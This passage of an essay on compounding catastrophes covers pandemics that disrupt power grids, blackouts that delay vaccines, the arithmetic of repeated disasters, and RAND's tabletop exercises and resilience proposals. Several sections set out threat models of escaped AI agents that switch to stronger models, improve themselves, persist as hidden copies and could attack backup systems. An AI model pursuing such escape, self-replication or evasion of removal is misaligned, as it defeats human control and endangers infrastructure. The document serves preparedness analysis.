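Air and colleagues point out that escaped agents could switch to a different model, and better ones keep becoming publicly available. An agent would have some reason not to switch, since a new model might not share its aims, but copies that people had told to spread might switch anyway. An agent that could do AI research well enough to improve itself or build a stronger successor would be a more serious threat. Barnett counts such models as catastrophically dangerous even if they could do little direct harm. The comparison with Conficker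 fails for them because a swarm could start out weak and use the months in which nobody managed to remove it to become the capable system in the bottom row of the table. That would take a lot of computing power, so defenders who could not find every copy might still prevent it by keeping the agents away from large data centres.

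## Whether one disaster makes the next harder to survive

The estimates so far mostly assume that a disaster strikes an otherwise healthy world, with the power on during a pandemic and hospitals coping during a blackout. This matters because a world that could recover from either disaster alone might not recover from both. The assumption would be reasonable if the disasters were unrelated, because two would rarely coincide. Suppose a severe pandemic and a months-long blackout each had a 1% chance of starting in any given year. Both would start in the same year about once in 10,000 years if they were independent, but about once in 500 years if a pandemic raised the chance of such a blackout to 20%.

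### A pandemic that empties control rooms

A power company can manage for a while without most of its office staff, but not without its control room operators. They work close together, and hardly anyone else can do their job. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) examined how food, water and energy supplies would hold up against a very deadly and very contagious disease. They found that a single infection can send a whole shift of operators into quarantine, so a company without a plan could run out of operators in a few weeks. Nuclear plants, which supply about 65% of France's electricity, are also vulnerable because they need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, which requires hundreds of specialists to work side by side.

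Power cuts could in turn spread the disease and keep more workers away, as in the Wildfire scenario. People without electricity or running water can't easily stay at home or wash their hands, and they can't work from home once the internet fails. For part of this loop, Mulhall and colleagues cite research estimating that a full ban on utility disconnections could have reduced COVID-19 infections by 9% and deaths by 15%. Utilities usually disconnect people over unpaid bills, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effects of a blackout.

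Good respirators could break the loop by keeping operators healthy. Patel and colleagues found no evidence that the United States had enough of them. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the country could quickly find about 7 million suitable respirators, most of them in private workplaces, but would need about 33 million. Both figures are very uncertain, but even the highest estimate of supply (12 million) is below the lowest estimate of need (16 million). National stockpiles probably do hold enough for the workers who make and deliver respirators, so production could continue while everyone else waited.

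Power companies kept the grid running through COVID-19, partly by having some operators live at work, which shows that planning helps. But COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of the people it infected than the diseases in these scenarios would, and a third of American water utilities still had staff shortages.

### A blackout during an epidemic

Vaccine factories need uninterrupted power for refrigeration and filtered air, and a batch that gets too warm may be useless. Mulhall and colleagues leave health care to later research, so the best evidence comes from smaller events. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack disrupted production at the drug company Merck, which had to borrow doses of one of its own vaccines from a US government stockpile. Later that year, Hurricane Maria cut power to factories in Puerto Rico that made many of the small saline bags used in American hospitals, and mainland hospitals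 ran short.

In both cases people could turn to stockpiles or to factories elsewhere. A blackout that affected several of the main vaccine-producing countries would leave fewer alternatives. Suppose restrictions had slowed an epidemic until infections doubled only once a month. If a blackout then delayed the vaccine by two months, four times as many people would catch the disease before the vaccine arrived. The figure could be higher, since the restrictions would be harder to keep up without power.

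A blackout cannot start a pandemic, so this link matters only if a pandemic is already under way. A cyberattack did coincide with a pandemic in May 2021, when criminals forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computers nationwide during COVID-19.

### Shutting down infrastructure to stop escaped agents

The most extreme measures in Gruetzemacher's plan for a hostile AI include switching off power and production, as the worst cyberattack would. A planned shutdown should be easier to reverse, because engineers could switch things off in a safe order and would know that the machines still worked. But it might have to last as long as the search for hidden copies of the AI. If leaders misjudged the threat, they would cause a blackout without any benefit.

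RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, part of a series on crises that advanced AI might cause, tested how officials might approach such a decision. Gregory Smith and three colleagues published the results in October 2025. Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers in a story set 12 to 18 months in the future.

In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they did not communicate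 or reveal any motive.

RAND ran the exercise four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all.

| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

In every run, participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was attacking.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Attitude to China |
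|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Escaped AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

Participants could not settle on a decisive response until they knew who was attacking, because the government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

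Participants also could not decide what to switch off. In all four runs, they questioned whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable systems first but didn't know which those were, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical industries. They could not judge how much harm the shutdowns would do, either.

Smith and colleagues report that participants said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Leaders might therefore order the widest shutdowns when they knew least about the threat. Even after learning that the attackers were AI agents, participants didn't know how to fight them. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could wreck the power grid. In every run they wanted backup systems for services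 such as finance, food and health care, because they expected the existing ones to be too badly compromised to recover easily.

Two-thirds of the participants were analysts, and the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread around the world. The exercises therefore do not show how likely such an attack is or exactly what a real government would do. But a real government could easily face the same uncertainty in the first week of a large cyberattack, whoever launched it.

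### Why the same disaster can happen again

A voltage surge blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025 because of a fault in how engineers controlled the grid. Once engineers correct such a fault, the danger from it largely goes away, because there is no attacker looking for another way to cause a blackout.

Recovery from a deliberate pandemic would be less complete. Survivors might develop a vaccine against the pathogen, but the knowledge of how to produce it would remain, and someone could use that knowledge to make a variant that the vaccine did not stop. The risk can persist even after eradication. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but two laboratories still hold the virus, and the United States still stockpiles vaccine in case the virus escapes or someone releases it.

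AI models are also hard to get rid of. Barnett points out that training a leading model normally involves running many copies on different machines and saving earlier versions, so many copies exist before anyone releases or steals one. Even if every copy were deleted, other people could train a similar model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 processors to train today would take about 400 after five years.

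Computer attacks fall somewhere in between. A software update can permanently close the gap that attackers used, at least on machines whose owners install it, but attackers can look for another. In all these cases, people can make a repeat less harmful but not impossible, so humanity may have to survive a series of disasters.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each disaster has a probability *p* of being final, and the disasters are independent. The chance of surviving *n* of them is:

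(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of ten disasters has a 2% chance of being final, regardless of the earlier ones, humanity has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of surviving all ten. At 5% each, the chance falls to 60%.

| Chance that each disaster is final | Survive 10 | Survive 20 | Survive 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

Humanity probably couldn't recover from a long series of disasters, even if it would very likely recover from any one of them. Its odds depend heavily on how likely each disaster is to cause extinction, which experts dispute. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters' answers implied that about 1% of catastrophes from engineered pathogens would end in extinction, while the biorisk experts' answers implied about a third. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving ten such catastrophes at the superforecasters' rate,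 but less than 2% at the biorisk experts' rate.

The formula assumes that the risk never changes. But the risk could fall if people learn from each disaster how to handle the next, or rise if a disaster leaves them with fewer experts, less money and less trust in their governments. The next table shows the chance of surviving ten disasters if the risk falls or rises by a fifth each time.

| After each disaster, the risk | Starting at 2% | Starting at 5% |
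|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | 91% | 80% |
| Stays the same | 82% | 60% |
| Rises by a fifth | 58% | 24% |

Learning makes an even bigger difference over a longer series. If the risk stayed at 5% per disaster, humanity would almost certainly eventually fail to survive one. If it started at 5% and fell by a fifth each time, the chance of surviving them all would level off at about 78%. But the first few disasters would still be nearly as dangerous as they would be without learning, so learning is of limited use if the initial risk is high.

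The time between disasters matters too. A country that has 30 years to recover can train new doctors and engineers and pay off its debts, and may end up stronger than before. If the next disaster comes after six months, the country will have suffered most of the damage and had little time to apply the lessons. A disaster in one of the three domains can bring on a disaster in another, which makes short gaps more likely.

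### What governments learned from COVID-19

South Korea shows that a country can learn from a small disaster. In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, killed 38 people there. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests faster in an emergency, and in early 2020 the country was testing for COVID-19 on a large scale within weeks.

COVID-19 was a much bigger lesson, for the whole world at once. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) reports seven million officially recorded deaths and 28 million excess deaths. It also describes an expert commission that studied 20 countries to find out what went wrong. The commission found that protection failed where people lived in overcrowded housing, could not afford to stop working or did not trust official advice. In Ethiopia, Indonesia and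 several other countries, lockdowns left some households hungry within days. Countries with universal health care, financial support and trusted institutions, including South Korea, New Zealand, Finland and Bhutan, did better.

Governments therefore know much of what to fix, but they have been slow to act. In May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which no country can yet join. It will open for signature only after countries adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments developed from them, according to the Pan American Health Organization. Governments extended the talks in May 2026. They now aim to have the annex ready for May 2027, more than seven years after COVID-19 began to spread, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

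In October 2026 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against. The declaration acknowledges that the world is not ready for the next pandemic and estimates that preparations are underfunded by $15 billion a year (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). An alliance of campaigners welcomed it but complained that it contained few measurable commitments or deadlines.

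Later that month, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a part of national security, instead of as optional health spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). Drug companies stand to gain from such spending, but officials and executives would hardly need to argue for it if COVID-19 had made preparedness budgets secure.

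Governments have made some practical progress, but they seem to have put into practice much less than scientists and planners learned from COVID-19. For example, the United States bought 375,000 reusable respirators in 2021, and in July 2026 it stopped funding the most dangerous research on pathogens. But those respirators are about 1% of the number that Mulhall and colleagues think vital workers would need.

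This record gives little reason to assume that every disaster would cut the risk of the next by a fifth. COVID-19 never came close to stopping food or power supplies, so a worse pandemic might shock governments into doing more. But it would also leave them with less money and fewer experts.

### RAND's case for resilience

If disasters are likely to recur and governments are slow to learn from them, it makes sense to prepare for many kinds of disaster at once. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by RAND in July, argues that such preparation should be central to national AI strategy. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good their safety devices are.

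Jackson argues that the winners of the AI race will be the countries that gain the most from AI after paying for its accidents. Governments usually treat it as a race to build or adopt the best systems. Suppose AI earns two countries $100 billion a year each. If AI accidents cost the first country $102 billion a year, it loses $2 billion. If the second keeps its accident costs 5% lower, it gains about $3 billion a year and could pull ahead even if it adopted AI later.

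Several of his recommendations would weaken the links between disasters. He says power and water companies should keep the ability to run without AI, for example by hand, even though this costs money. Data centres should be able to isolate one misbehaving AI system without switching off everything else in the building. This would address the problem in the Robot Insurgency exercises, where participants wanted to shut down particular systems but did not know how. He notes that most such measures work even when nobody knows who or what caused the incident.

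Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, including human extinction, though he thinks the same preparations might have some value there. These preparations seem most useful against pandemics, blackouts and escaped agents that are still fairly weak. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could also attack the backup systems. But resilience could help prevent an AI from gaining that advantage, since a country with working manual controls would be harder to take over.

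The main obstacle may be that a company that pays for protection shares the benefits with others. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, researchers worried that companies would not pay to protect themselves if they could still suffer from their neighbours' weaknesses, and Jackson expects the same problem with AI. A power company that keeps its manual controls pays for them every year, but much of the benefit goes to the hospitals, waterworks and vaccine factories it supplies.
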